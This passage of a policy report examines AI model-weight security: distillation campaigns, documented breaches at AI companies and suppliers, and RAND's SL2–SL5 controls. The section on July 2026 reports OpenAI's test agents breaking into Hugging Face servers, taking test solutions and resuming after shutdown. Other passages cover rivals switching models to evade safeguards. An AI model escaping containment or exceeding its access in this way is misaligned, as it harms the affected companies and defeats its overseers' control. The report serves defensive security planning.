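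Individual accounts may not look suspicious either. Over ten days, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through a network of 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day. Many ordinary Claude customers send more than that. Finding the campaign requires connecting the accounts through their payment details, timing and prompts, and the developer has most of that information.

Anthropic can require suspicious customers to verify their identity, and bans those who fail. It has trained classifiers to recognize extraction attempts, and it tries to trace accounts to an organization so it can block them together. Customers now receive a summary of Claude's reasoning, and a newer safeguard stops new accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation to make the model reveal more.

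Safeguards on one model can lead copiers to target another. Zhipu gave up on copying the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model after its safeguards spoiled the results, then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because it thought their safeguards were weaker. Customer checks also do little to stop a legitimate customer's software supplier from recording and selling transcripts.

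The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers that are less useful for training. This could work, but if a developer suspects the wrong customer, it will be selling degraded answers to someone innocent who may not notice.

Cloud companies that sell access to a developer's model can help detect distillation, because distillers spread their requests across several sellers. These companies can check their own customers and compare suspicious patterns with the developer, as the agencies recommend. But a company that supplies only the building and machines would see encrypted requests from paying customers and could not tell which of them are training a rival model.

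### Whether ideas should stay secret

Some people would question whether a developer should try this hard to contain ideas. Rivals often discover the same technique independently, and researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that some insights give an advantage for only weeks. On this view, secrecy delays rivals only briefly and continually slows the developer's own research.

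Secrecy can also hold back safety work. For example, RLHF's inventors published it in 2017, and other developers then used it to make their models more helpful and better behaved. If it had stayed secret, a rival would have lost a commercial advantage, but many people would also have used worse-behaved models, and outside researchers would have taken longer to find the method's flaws.

The RAND researchers describe what it would take to protect an insight from a given attacker, but they take no position on which insights developers should keep secret. They do suggest paying particular attention to techniques that cheaply improve a finished model, since a small group could apply these to public models without paying to train its own. They call it "highly contested" whether the spread of more general improvements is good for society.

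The experts disagreed in a similar way about the most restrictive measures. Both sides generally agreed that strong security was needed and would be expensive, but they differed on whether the protection was worth the disruption for a particular company.

The case for openness seems strongest against ISL4 and ISL5, where travel bans and isolated compartments would make ordinary research difficult. It is weak against the first two levels, because leaving passwords exposed or former employees' accounts open doesn't help anyone's research. Theft is also a poor substitute for publication, since it gives the insight to one rival and leaves everyone else, including safety researchers, without it.

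## Recorded security failures at AI companies and their suppliers

Thieves have taken research secrets, email and source code from AI companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, and no confirmed case appears to have come out since. The known incidents therefore cannot show how someone would steal a frontier model, but they do show which systems attackers got into, what they took, and whether a better data center would have stopped them.

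### Research secrets at OpenAI and Google

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a *New York Times* story, cites two people familiar with the incident who said the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told employees in April 2023 but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker had taken no customer or partner information and was probably a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

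A more secure data center would have made no difference, because the conversations took place outside the boundary around the models, which was not breached. Nobody has said publicly how valuable the details were. If the executives were right about the hacker, someone near the bottom of RAND's scale of attackers obtained OpenAI's design secrets, which makes their second reason also less reassuring than they seem to have thought. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a manager at OpenAI, wrote to its board afterwards that the company was not doing enough to keep its secrets from foreign governments such as China's.

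Google's loss is better documented because it led to a trial. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, software engineer Linwei Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese startup and began founding another. He told potential investors that he could copy Google's technology and adapt it to make an AI supercomputer. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before leaving Google.

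A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft counts but threw out the espionage counts because there was too little evidence that Ding had intended to benefit the Chinese government or known that he would (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Ding was sentenced to one year in prison minus a day, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network.

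This case tests fairly directly whether a strong data center is enough, because Google runs its own data centers and designs its own accelerators. Ding stole part of the design of those data centers by copying documents. As plain text, 2,000 pages would pass through the 10-megabit cap from the earlier example in about five seconds, though diagrams would take longer. He copied the files to an account in Google's own cloud, so they may not have appeared to be leaving the company. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. It still went on for about 11 months, and a more careful insider would presumably have left less evidence.

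Developers can stop some attacks on their staff. In 2024, a suspected China-based group called SweetSpecter posed as a ChatGPT user and sent OpenAI employees support requests with attached malware that would have let the group take screenshots and copy data. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI said its existing controls had kept the emails out of employees' company inboxes. The company's email filters stopped the attack, and data center security played no part.

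### Two state intrusions at Microsoft

Microsoft runs one of the largest clouds and also develops AI, so its security failures can affect both. In 2023, a group linked to China broke into the email accounts of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board (2024), a US government panel, found that the group had obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens.

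A stolen token gives access to one person's account, but the signing key let the group create valid tokens for other people's accounts without stealing anything from them. Microsoft had issued the key for consumer accounts and meant to retire it in March 2021. Because of a flaw in how Microsoft checked tokens, the key also worked for essentially any account on its business email service.

In this case, the operator's failure harmed its customers. Guards and encrypted hardware would probably not have helped, but better handling of keys in the operator's cloud management software, which is also part of the infrastructure layer, would have prevented the intrusion. The Board called the intrusion preventable and said that other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. A frontier developer that relied on a cloud company's login service could presumably lose control of an administrator's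 account in the same way, without any mistake by its own staff.

A few months later, in late November 2023, a Russian state group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard broke into the company's systems by a simpler method, guessing the password of an old test account (Microsoft, 2024). The account's permissions let the group read the email of senior leaders and of employees in cybersecurity and legal roles. Microsoft detected the intrusion on January 12, 2024, and announced it that month, saying it had no evidence of access to source code or AI systems.

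By March, Microsoft (2024) had found that the group was using information from the stolen emails to get into some of its source code repositories and internal systems. Some of the emails contained secrets that customers had shared with Microsoft, such as credentials. The company still had no evidence that anyone had compromised the systems it hosts for customers.

The attackers breached Microsoft's office systems but apparently not its data centers. Customers were still exposed, because a credential emailed to a cloud operator is only as safe as the operator's email. Secure buildings and hardware are therefore not enough even on the operator's side, since the operator also has staff accounts and old test systems to protect.

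### Suppliers and accidental leaks

OpenAI used a company called Mixpanel to analyze how software developers used the website where they manage their access to OpenAI's models. In November 2025, an attacker broke into Mixpanel and exported some of the data. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the stolen data included names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers, but no conversations, passwords or keys. Mixpanel noticed the intruder on November 9 and gave OpenAI the affected data on November 25. OpenAI then stopped using Mixpanel and began wider security reviews of its suppliers.

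This was a small loss, and it brought nobody close to a model. An attacker would mainly use the data for phishing, as OpenAI warned its customers. OpenAI could not have prevented the intrusion by securing its own data centers or laptops. It could only have given Mixpanel less data or chosen a different supplier.

The breach at Mercor in 2026 was more serious. Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to help produce training data for AI models. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company works for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and that it confirmed a breach that may have exposed sensitive company and user data. The attackers got in through LiteLLM, a widely used open-source AI package that someone had tampered with, so the breach did not require a mistake by any of the three developers.

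Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The article suggests that the attackers may have obtained the methods developers use to train their models, though it is unclear whether they did, or how much a rival could learn from what Mercor held. But a company that produces training data has to know what its customers want their models to learn, which is the kind of knowledge RAND's researchers worry about. The security company Halborn (2026) points out that knowing how a developer collects its data could also help an attacker poison it.

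In spring 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent, by publishing a file that allowed outsiders to recover the code. The OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026) describes this as a leak rather than a hack and warns that the code could help future attackers. Claude Code is a program that uses Anthropic's models, so the leak did not include any weights. The failure was in how Anthropic released its software. The file went straight to a public site for distributing packages, so no data center operator would have had a chance to stop it.

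### OpenAI's agents in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. CBS News' *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack* reports that OpenAI said its system did this by itself. The agents gained administrator control over several groups of Hugging Face's servers and took solutions to a test from the company's production database. They also reached OpenAI's own research computers. Nanos and colleagues trace related activity back to May. OpenAI discovered it on July 4 and shut it down, but the agents resumed four days later. OpenAI created the agents, chose their tasks and ran the environment that was supposed to contain them, so it bears most of the responsibility. Better infrastructure, with stronger isolation between machines, might have limited the damage.

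### Cases where the infrastructure is weaker

Most of these failures happened at developers or their suppliers, but there is good evidence that infrastructure can be less secure than either. Nanos and colleagues tested 25 cloud providers for the research company SemiAnalysis and found very basic faults at some of them. One provider's dashboard was supposed to show each customer only its own monitoring data, but the key it used gave access to every customer's. Incorrect settings at another provider revealed 532 names and addresses on an internal network, including some belonging to other customers.

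The most worrying example was a provider whose software was more than two years out of date. One of its customers sold access to AI models over the internet. The testers concluded that an attacker could have read the requests sent to that company and perhaps changed the answers. A changed answer could make a coding agent run a malicious command on its user's computer. A poorly secured data center can therefore give an attacker a route into a developer's laptops, even if the developer keeps nothing valuable in that data center.

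Renting whole machines lets frontier developers avoid many, but not all, of these problems. Many AI servers contain a network card with its own processor, memory and operating system. If one customer tampers with the card, the change can remain after the provider wipes the server for the next customer. The testers found at least one affected machine after checking only a handful of providers for this exposure. Even Microsoft's Azure, which SemiAnalysis rates highly, had an outdated Nvidia driver in one of the environments tested.

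The testers showed what an attacker could do, but they do not report that anyone had used the faults to steal a model. The evidence is still strong, because the testers used known weaknesses and the providers confirmed fixes or let the testers check them. For a startup that shares machines at one of the worse providers, the data center is probably the easier target.

There is much less evidence of actual theft through a data center. The 2025 report that TIME described came from Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. Edouard and Jeremie Harris, who wrote it, spent a year on the research and visited a large technology company's data center with former special forces personnel. They say they learned from interviews with officials and data center operators that attackers had stolen intellectual property from a leading US company's AI data center. TIME did not name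 the company or report what the attackers took.

The Harrises also heard about an attack on a component of another data center that would have shut the center down for months if it had succeeded. They estimate that a different kind of attack, costing as little as $20,000, could disable a $2 billion data center for six months to a year. A developer cannot prevent this kind of physical sabotage by securing its accounts or code.

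Gladstone was equally critical of the laboratories. A former OpenAI researcher described two weaknesses that could have let a state steal weights. Someone had reported one of them on the company's internal messaging system, but OpenAI left it unfixed for months. OpenAI replied that the claims appeared outdated and did not reflect its current practices. Much of this is secondhand, and outsiders cannot check it because the public version of the report leaves out the details. The unnamed theft has not been established, but data centers are not necessarily safe just because the better-documented thefts happened elsewhere.

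### Why the public record is incomplete

A company may never notice that someone has copied its model weights. The 2023 intrusion at Microsoft lasted at least several weeks, and a customer, the State Department, noticed it before Microsoft did. The department could see the relevant log only because it paid for a premium license, and it had written its own rule to search that log for suspicious activity. The rule had produced false alarms before, and the intruders' activity could have been mistaken for normal use. The intrusion's start date is uncertain because Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days. When the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its review, Microsoft had drawn up 46 hypotheses but still did not know how or when the intruders had obtained the signing key they used.

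Hugging Face similarly detected and contained the intrusion by OpenAI's agents on July 13, 2026, six days before OpenAI found what its agents were doing. In both cases, another organization had its own records and a reason to check them. If a thief copied a developer's weights and ran them privately, there might be no other organization with records that would reveal the theft.

Companies also choose what to tell the public. OpenAI announced the failed phishing attempt of 2024, but its 2023 breach became public only when a newspaper reported it more than a year later. Microsoft admitted to the Board in November 2023 that a public statement about the cause of the email intrusion was wrong, but did not correct it until March 2024. One cloud provider's marketing department twice asked Nanos and colleagues to remove or soften a finding about exposed machines. Early statements can also be honest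 but too optimistic, so they are weak evidence that nothing else happened. A week after discovering the Russian group, Microsoft said it had no evidence of access to source code, but it found such evidence within two months.

Invented numbers can illustrate how strong a piece of evidence the absence of confirmed weight theft is. Suppose a victim has a 20 percent chance of detecting a theft of weights, and a detected theft has a 50 percent chance of becoming public. Each theft then has a 10 percent chance of becoming public. If there had been five thefts, the chance that we would have heard of none of them is 0.9^5, or about 59 percent. With 30 thefts, it would be about 4 percent. On these assumptions, the absence of reports is good evidence against dozens of thefts but very weak evidence against a handful.

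The record probably also misrepresents who the attackers are and which layer they attack. Criminals often want attention, while a spy agency would normally keep quiet. According to the OECD's summary, the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed responsibility for the Mercor breach. Breaches of personal data are also harder to hide because the company has to warn the people affected, whereas a theft of weights might harm only the developer. A state's theft of weights through a data center's hardware or management network might therefore be one of the incidents least likely to become public.

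For this reason, counting the cases cannot show that developers are usually the weaker side. The OpenAI forum and the Ding case are enough to support a narrower claim, that companies have lost valuable AI knowledge through staff systems and suppliers without anyone breaking into a data center. The theft of Microsoft's signing key is equally good evidence that a customer can meet its own security responsibilities and still lose data because its operator failed.

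### The cases compared

The last column asks whether stronger infrastructure, including the operator's cloud software, would have prevented the loss.

| Case | What failed, and in which layer | What was lost or exposed | Would stronger infrastructure have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Staff messaging; developer | Design details | No |
| Linwei Ding, 2022–2023 | Control of an insider; developer | Over 2,000 pages on Google's AI supercomputers | No |
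| Microsoft and the China-linked group, 2023 | Signing key and token checks; operator | Email at 22 organizations | Yes, through better key management |
| Microsoft and the Russian group, 2023–2024 | Old test account; the company's office systems | Staff email, customers' secrets, access to some source code | No |
| Mixpanel, 2025 | Analytics company; supplier | Names, emails and account details | No |
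| Mercor, 2026 | Tampered open-source package; supplier | Company and user data, possibly training methods | No |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Software release process; developer | Source code | No |
| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | Containment of agents; mainly developer | Test solutions and control of Hugging Face servers | Partly |
| SemiAnalysis tests, 2026 | Separation of customers; operator | Customer information visible to testers | Yes |
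| Gladstone's unnamed case, reported in 2025 | Not public; data center | Unspecified intellectual property | Possibly, but the details are not public |

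## What the developer has to add to a secure data center

In most of these cases, only the developer or one of its suppliers could have prevented the loss. The necessary controls are mostly familiar. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, recommends many of them as basic practice, and RAND describes how strict they need to be against each class of attacker. Developers find them hard to adopt because nearly all of them interfere with researchers' work.

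### Fewer copies and narrower access

A developer cannot protect copies of the weights that it doesn't know about. For SL2, RAND wants the weights kept only on servers, never on laptops, with regular searches for copies that break the rules. For SL3, the weights are kept in a few centrally managed places, and each new full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. These rules stop attackers from getting the weights from forgotten backups and stolen machines. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, mentioned that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops. The drawback of the rules is that researchers can no longer keep a checkpoint wherever they are working.

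A single copy is still easy to steal if many people can read the file. Most researchers only need to run the model, train it further or examine parts of it, and a narrow interface can let them do this without giving them the file. RAND suggests three designs for SL3. The first offers only a few functions that the security team has checked, such as sending text in and getting text back. Choosing safe functions is hard, because even one that returns a single weight lets an attacker collect all the weights by calling it repeatedly. The second lets researchers run any code on the server but limits what comes out, perhaps to 1 gigabyte per person per month. The third gives people unrestricted use of the weights in a room with no outside connections, as long as no electronic devices go in or out.

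With that monthly quota, a thief who controlled one account would need about 42 years to remove the 2-terabyte model from the earlier example, even after shrinking it to 4 bits per parameter. With all 100 accounts that RAND would allow this kind of access, the theft would take five months. So the number of accounts matters as much as the quota. RAND would let at most 50 people use the isolated room and at most 20 make copies, compared with the roughly 1,000 employees in Dean's estimate.

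Some of RAND's experts thought the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Good interfaces make the cut easier, because they let people keep working with a model without being able to copy its weights. But much popular software for debugging models and studying their internals needs full access to the weights, so somebody would have to rewrite it.

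### Logins, devices and approvals

An ordinary second factor, such as a phone code, doesn't stop a competent phishing attack, because the fake login page passes the victim's password and code to the real site while they are still valid. RAND cites a phishing service that could get around such codes for $400 a month. A hardware security key resists this attack because its response works only for the real site's address. RAND requires these keys at SL2 for anything that touches the weights, and wants people to use them again after as little as 60 seconds. Repeating the check so often is annoying, but it is one of the cheapest controls available.

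An attacker who controls a laptop can still wait for its owner to log in, so the developer also has to harden employees' computers by installing updates quickly and permitting few programs. At SL4, people with sensitive access use something closer to a Chromebook than a normal computer. Researchers who like to install their own tools would need a second machine for that.

With short-lived, least-privilege access, an account can do only what its current work requires, and the permission expires. At SL3, nobody has permanent access to sensitive systems. This limits what an attacker gains from a stolen login and keeps attackers from using forgotten credentials, such as the unrevoked LiteLLM key. The Frontier Model Forum also tells companies to avoid "static or persistent credentials". But a training run can outlast a researcher's permission, so the run needs its own identity. If renewing access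 takes a day instead of a minute, people will probably ask for more than they need.

For the most sensitive actions, such as copying weights or changing the code that handles them, the developer can require the two-person approval described earlier, which also stops a single bribed employee. RAND stresses that nobody should be able to bypass the rule, for example with a button that forces a change through. At SL4, RAND adds a wait of at least 24 hours, so that an attacker who controls several employees' machines can't propose and approve a change overnight. The wait also delays small, legitimate fixes. Developers should probably keep the list of protected actions short, or reviewers will start approving changes without reading them.

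### Software and networks

The reproducible builds described earlier for enclave software can also protect training code and internal tools. The cluster then runs only code with a valid signature, which stops an intruder from running his own program. It doesn't stop malicious code that was added before the code was signed, for instance in an open-source package.

Vetting those packages takes a lot of work. At SL4, RAND asks for software that meets level 3 of SLSA, an industry specification for recording how software was built. But RAND notes that SLSA doesn't cover a program's dependencies or show whether the source code is malicious. It also thinks popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict review because they depend on so many other packages. The developer would have to put great effort into securing these platforms or write its own. An easier but partial measure is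 to install packages only from an internal store of approved versions and to delay new releases for some days, in case somebody else discovers a problem first. Urgent security fixes would need a faster route.

Separate networks for office work and research block another route of attack. Email, web browsing and video calls stay on the office network, while code, checkpoints and access to the cluster stay on the research network. An employee who opens a malicious attachment then exposes her office machine but not her research session. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this doesn't replace the zero-trust checks described earlier. Research discussions, where the intruder at OpenAI found design details, also have to stay on the research network. Researchers need a second machine or login, and moving text and results between the two networks takes some effort.

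### Employees and AI agents

An insider threat program combines background checks, monitoring for unusual access and a clear way to report concerns. At SL3, RAND recommends extensive screening every six months for people with access to the weights. Colleagues may be as useful as software for detecting insider threats. RAND cites a US Defense Department report that found that in almost 40 percent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest.

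Staff lose privacy and some trust, and screening could drive away people the developer needs. Thiergart says that a very high proportion of technical staff at American AI companies are not US citizens, and that government clearances are too slow for the industry.

AI agents need similar limits. A developer can give each agent its own identity, permissions for only one task, and credentials that expire when the task ends. In the earlier example of the failed training run, an agent that could read the checkpoint but not copy it elsewhere would have had to ask a person before following the attacker's instructions. An agent is a poor second approver for another agent's work because the same malicious text could fool both. These limits slow research more as agents do more of it, because more of the work has to wait for people to approve it.

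### Logs, attack tests and rehearsals

Some controls make the others more reliable but don't block an attack route themselves. At SL2, RAND wants all sensitive activity recorded in a log that people can add to but not edit. At SL4, a one-way link can send these records to a separate network, where an intruder who has become an administrator on the original network can't reach them.

The developer still has to review the logs. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) sets a January 2027 goal of having central records of all the company's critical AI development and using AI to search them for signs of attack and for concerning behavior by insiders, "both human and AI". Using AI may be the only practical way to review so much material, though the reviewing model could have the same faults as the models it monitors.

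Outside testers check whether the controls work. For SL3, RAND recommends giving an elite team the system's design, its source code and an employee's credentials. The test shows what an attacker can do with a stolen login, which is more useful than confirming that somebody can steal one. At SL4, the developer also runs software inside the protected area that constantly tries to copy itself out. RAND also includes decoys, such as a fake set of weights that triggers an alarm when anyone opens it, but many of its experts thought decoys were ineffective.

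The developer needs a rehearsed response because large transfers can finish in minutes. The person on duty needs advance authority to end sessions and freeze transfers, and a way to reach the data center operator that doesn't depend on the company's chat system. Researchers will sometimes lose hours of work to a false alarm.

### How the requirements rise from SL2 to SL5

RAND's levels are cumulative, so each column of the table adds to the ones before it.

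| | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | On servers only | In a few centrally managed places | Physically separate machines, with hardware limits on output | A completely isolated network or special tamperproof devices |
| Access | Hardware security keys | Narrow interfaces and two-person approval | Simple special-purpose hardware at every outside connection | Nobody works alone |
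| Software | Security updates within 7 days on personal devices and 21 in production | Critical updates within 2 and 7 days | Thorough review of every application | Only in-house software or an extremely reliable source |
| Staff | Regular training and mock phishing | Background checks and an insider program | Occasional integrity tests; vetting of investors | Physical protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material |
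| Testing | Outside penetration test | Elite team with code and credentials | Testers with experience of foreign intelligence services | Permanent team searching for unknown flaws |
| Independent layers | None specified | 2 | 4 | 8 |

SL2 mostly requires standard security practices, applied everywhere. SL3 adds defenses against an attacker who is already inside or has a stolen login. At SL4, developers stop relying on software alone at critical points, and the security team grows from at least two dozen people to about 100. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't meet SL4's storage rules, so from SL4 on the developer also needs an unusually cooperative data center operator.

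Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, which roughly fits later reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The blogger Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic recommends that the industry reach SL4 and guard against insiders, including the chief executive. But Anthropic says of its industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

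### Successive barriers

Adding a second barrier on the same route lowers the attacker's chance of success by multiplication:

chance of success = chance of passing the first barrier × chance of passing the second after passing the first

Suppose an attempt to take over an account succeeds with probability 0.40, as in the earlier illustration, but copying the weights also requires a second person's approval, which an attacker can obtain or forge with probability 0.10. If the two barriers are independent, an attack by this route succeeds with probability 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04. With the strong data center from the earlier illustration, the total risk would fall from 41 percent to about 5 percent.

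If the second person approves by clicking a button in a tool that uses the same login system, an attacker who took over the first account by compromising that system can log in as the second person too. His chance of passing the second barrier is then close to 1, and the route still succeeds with a probability near 0.40. A company could easily end up somewhere in between. If a quarter of successful takeovers also gave the attacker control of the login system, the probability would be 0.40 × (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.10) = 0.13.

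RAND recommends single sign-on, a shared login system, even at SL1 because it leaves fewer logins to defend. A developer can keep it for everyday work, but have approvers sign with a separate hardware key and have the server that holds the weights check those signatures itself.

The independent layers in RAND's table serve the same purpose. A layer counts only if the security team believes it would hold after every other layer had completely failed. Testers attack each layer separately, and if one fails, RAND considers the system's security to have failed. The number of layers rises because states have more zero-days, flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A few good layers may stop an attacker with two zero-days but not one with 50. A single planted administrator or a flaw in a widely used chip could defeat several layers at once, so multiplying the small failure probabilities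 of SL5's eight layers would make it look safer than it is.

### The draft standard for SL5

RAND's list for SL5 is a benchmark, and engineers need a specification to build from. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have begun to write one in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with government specialists, data center companies and engineers from frontier developers. Their preliminary draft, dated March 2026 and released in May, covers only the measures that take years to prepare. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft is mainly meant for a developer that is close to fully automating AI research and whose best model would be worth more used internally than sold.

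The design centers on the "Weight Enclave", an isolated group of machines in one building, not a protected area on a chip as the name might suggest. It holds the most sensitive models and everything that needs direct access to them, and it is part of a larger research network with no internet connection. Only tested and signed code may run inside the Weight Enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Experiments devised by AI models run outside it, on machines with few privileges.

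The hardware limits how much data can leave the Weight Enclave, so the limit holds even if nobody notices a theft. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing a model's reasoning from its answers or summarizing results before they leave. They haven't yet set a number for the limit. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media, which may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. They mention a daily exchange of physical media as a speculative workaround.

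People work in "Red Zones", which follow US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. Such rooms normally have no windows, allow no wireless devices, and have two interlocking doors at the entrance. A Red Zone could be in a San Francisco office, so researchers need not move to the data center. Only staff in the highest of five vetting tiers may enter without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. The draft also requires two people to approve operations on the weights. It suggests enforcing this by splitting a cryptographic secret between them, which would protect against the shared login problem.

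The long lead times come from construction, staff vetting and especially chips. Chip makers have to design in security features before manufacturing starts, so developers have to request them years ahead. Current accelerators are not secure enough. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, still depend on the main processor's enclave to isolate their memory. Existing designs also don't prevent an attacker from combining approved operations in a way that leaks the weights.

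The draft places most of its demands on "the organization". If the developer rents its data center, they would divide roughly like this:

| Demand | Who would have to meet it |
|---|---|
| Build and guard the Red Zones | Operator at the data center; developer at its offices |
| Cap the data leaving the Weight Enclave | Operator installs the hardware; developer sets the limit |
| Encrypt links between sites with devices from two makers | Both |
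| Inspect hardware for tampering | Mostly the operator |
| Test and sign all code in the Weight Enclave | Developer |
| Screen incoming data for poisoned or malicious content | Developer |
| Approve operations on the weights in pairs | Developer |
| Vet and monitor staff | Each for its own people |
| Add keys, memory isolation and tamper protection to accelerators | Chip maker, if its customers ask early enough |

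Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without government help, and that the best available methods for finding poisoned data don't work against sophisticated attackers. Their draft doesn't yet include measures specific to misaligned AI. They name senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic in the acknowledgments, but say this doesn't imply endorsement.

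### An order of work

RAND generally advises developers to finish one security level before investing in the next. But if they have to move up several levels within a few years, it advises them to start the slowest measures in parallel.

A developer could make a good start within months by issuing security keys, deleting stray copies, canceling old credentials, requiring a second approval for copying weights, cutting back its agents' permissions and rehearsing its response to an incident. None of these steps needs a new building or new research. Narrow interfaces, separate research networks and vetted dependencies would probably take a year or more, because they change how most of the research staff work. Red Zones and better accelerators take several years.

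Gekker and colleagues describe another long-term project, the secure weight module. This tamper-resistant device would store the weights, do all the computing inside and accept only a few commands. RAND thought a similar device would be far more robust than its other suggestions, but knew of no working example. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the highest security level.

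Anthropic's experience suggests that even the ordinary work is slow. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), in February 2026 the company was considering a small mock research environment with isolated networks, to see how extreme security would affect productivity. In May, it postponed the first results to put more people on general hardening, and said it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype environments and was running work in them to measure the effect on productivity. It aims to finish most of the hardening by July 2027. But it also considers it plausible that its AI systems will automate the work of large research teams, including AI researchers, as soon as early 2027. If so, the situation that Thiergart and colleagues designed SL5 for could arrive before the protection is in place.

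If developers don't have time to protect everything, they should start with their best unreleased models. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes that developers commit to a stricter default standard for any internal model that poses more risk than their best public one.

### Whether isolation would cripple research

Researchers move fast partly because they can try new code, share results and look things up freely. Thiergart herself says that the extreme compartmentalization typical of US government programs would reduce productivity too much to be practical, and that few engineers would agree to move to a remote data center. RAND's experts disagreed about limits on output. Some thought developers could adopt them without much harm to legitimate work, while others thought they would severely harm it and add little security.

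The reply is that only some research needs the most sensitive weights. People can test ideas on smaller models, prepare data and analyze results elsewhere. The draft standard applies its strictest isolation to the work that does need those weights, and lets the wider research network run experimental code. But that network is still cut off from the internet, and researchers who study a model's internals could no longer explore it interactively. Anthropic has not published how much its prototypes reduce productivity, though its plan to run some models in isolated environments soon suggests that it no longer considers isolation hopeless for that purpose.

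This objection seems convincing against applying SL5 controls to a whole company today. It is much weaker against SL3 controls, where most of the burden is waiting for approvals and using less convenient tools.

### Whether a determined state would get in anyway

The most expensive controls may be wasted if the most pessimistic of RAND's experts are right about top-priority state operations. A skeptic could add that companies asked for real isolation will build something weaker and claim it is equivalent.

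Even if all of this is true, defence is still worthwhile because most attackers do not conduct such operations. RAND says the most capable states prioritize only a handful at a time, so a developer that can stop ordinary state operations has removed most of the threat. AI is also making weaker attackers more dangerous. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, frontier agents can now carry out complex hacking tasks on their own, and Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in a widely used test of these skills.

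Delaying theft is useful even against a state. If better controls cut the chance of theft from a hypothetical 60 percent a year to 20 percent, the chance over two years would fall from 84 to 36 percent. A model stolen at the end of that time would also be worth less. But a state might still succeed, so a developer should not rely on the weights never leaking. It should decide in advance whom it would warn and what it would do if the weights leaked.

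### Whether theft matters when open models are close behind

The best models with public weights trail the best commercial ones by only months. One view is that heavy security is therefore a waste of money, because a thief gains little that he couldn't download for free a few months later.

This argument is fairly good for a model already on sale, because keeping it secret for years achieves little if a free model will match it within months. But a thief inside the developer's systems would probably look for the newest model, which may be well ahead of anything the public can use. A few months' lead could also matter much more if models speed up AI research, because whoever has the better model can use it to build the next one. And a stolen research insight could help a rival move ahead instead of just catching up.

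Open models also do nothing to prevent sabotage, because an attacker who only wants to corrupt a model doesn't care whether a similar one is free to download. Thiergart argues that the incentive to sabotage a rival's models increases steeply when two countries are close together and AI is automating research. An attack at that point could make the victim lose its lead permanently. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether answers come from a specific set of weights, which could reveal that someone had swapped or altered a finished model. It would not detect a backdoor introduced during training, so developers need to protect their training data and code however good open models become.

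## Who is responsible for each layer, and who checks

Outside auditors examine many data center operators and AI developers, but they usually look at one company at a time and use standards written for ordinary business computing. Laws on frontier AI mostly let developers describe their own security. A control can therefore be missing even when the operator and the developer have both passed every check that applies to them.

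### How gaps open between operator and developer

Cloud contracts such as CoreWeave's give the operator and the developer each a list of layers to look after. This works well for jobs that one company can do alone, such as guarding a gate or resetting a password, but not for jobs that need both companies. Recognizing a theft, for example, takes both the operator's view of the transfer and the developer's knowledge of its purpose. If the contract makes the operator responsible for "the network" and the developer for "its accounts", each can reasonably assume that recognizing thefts is the other's job.

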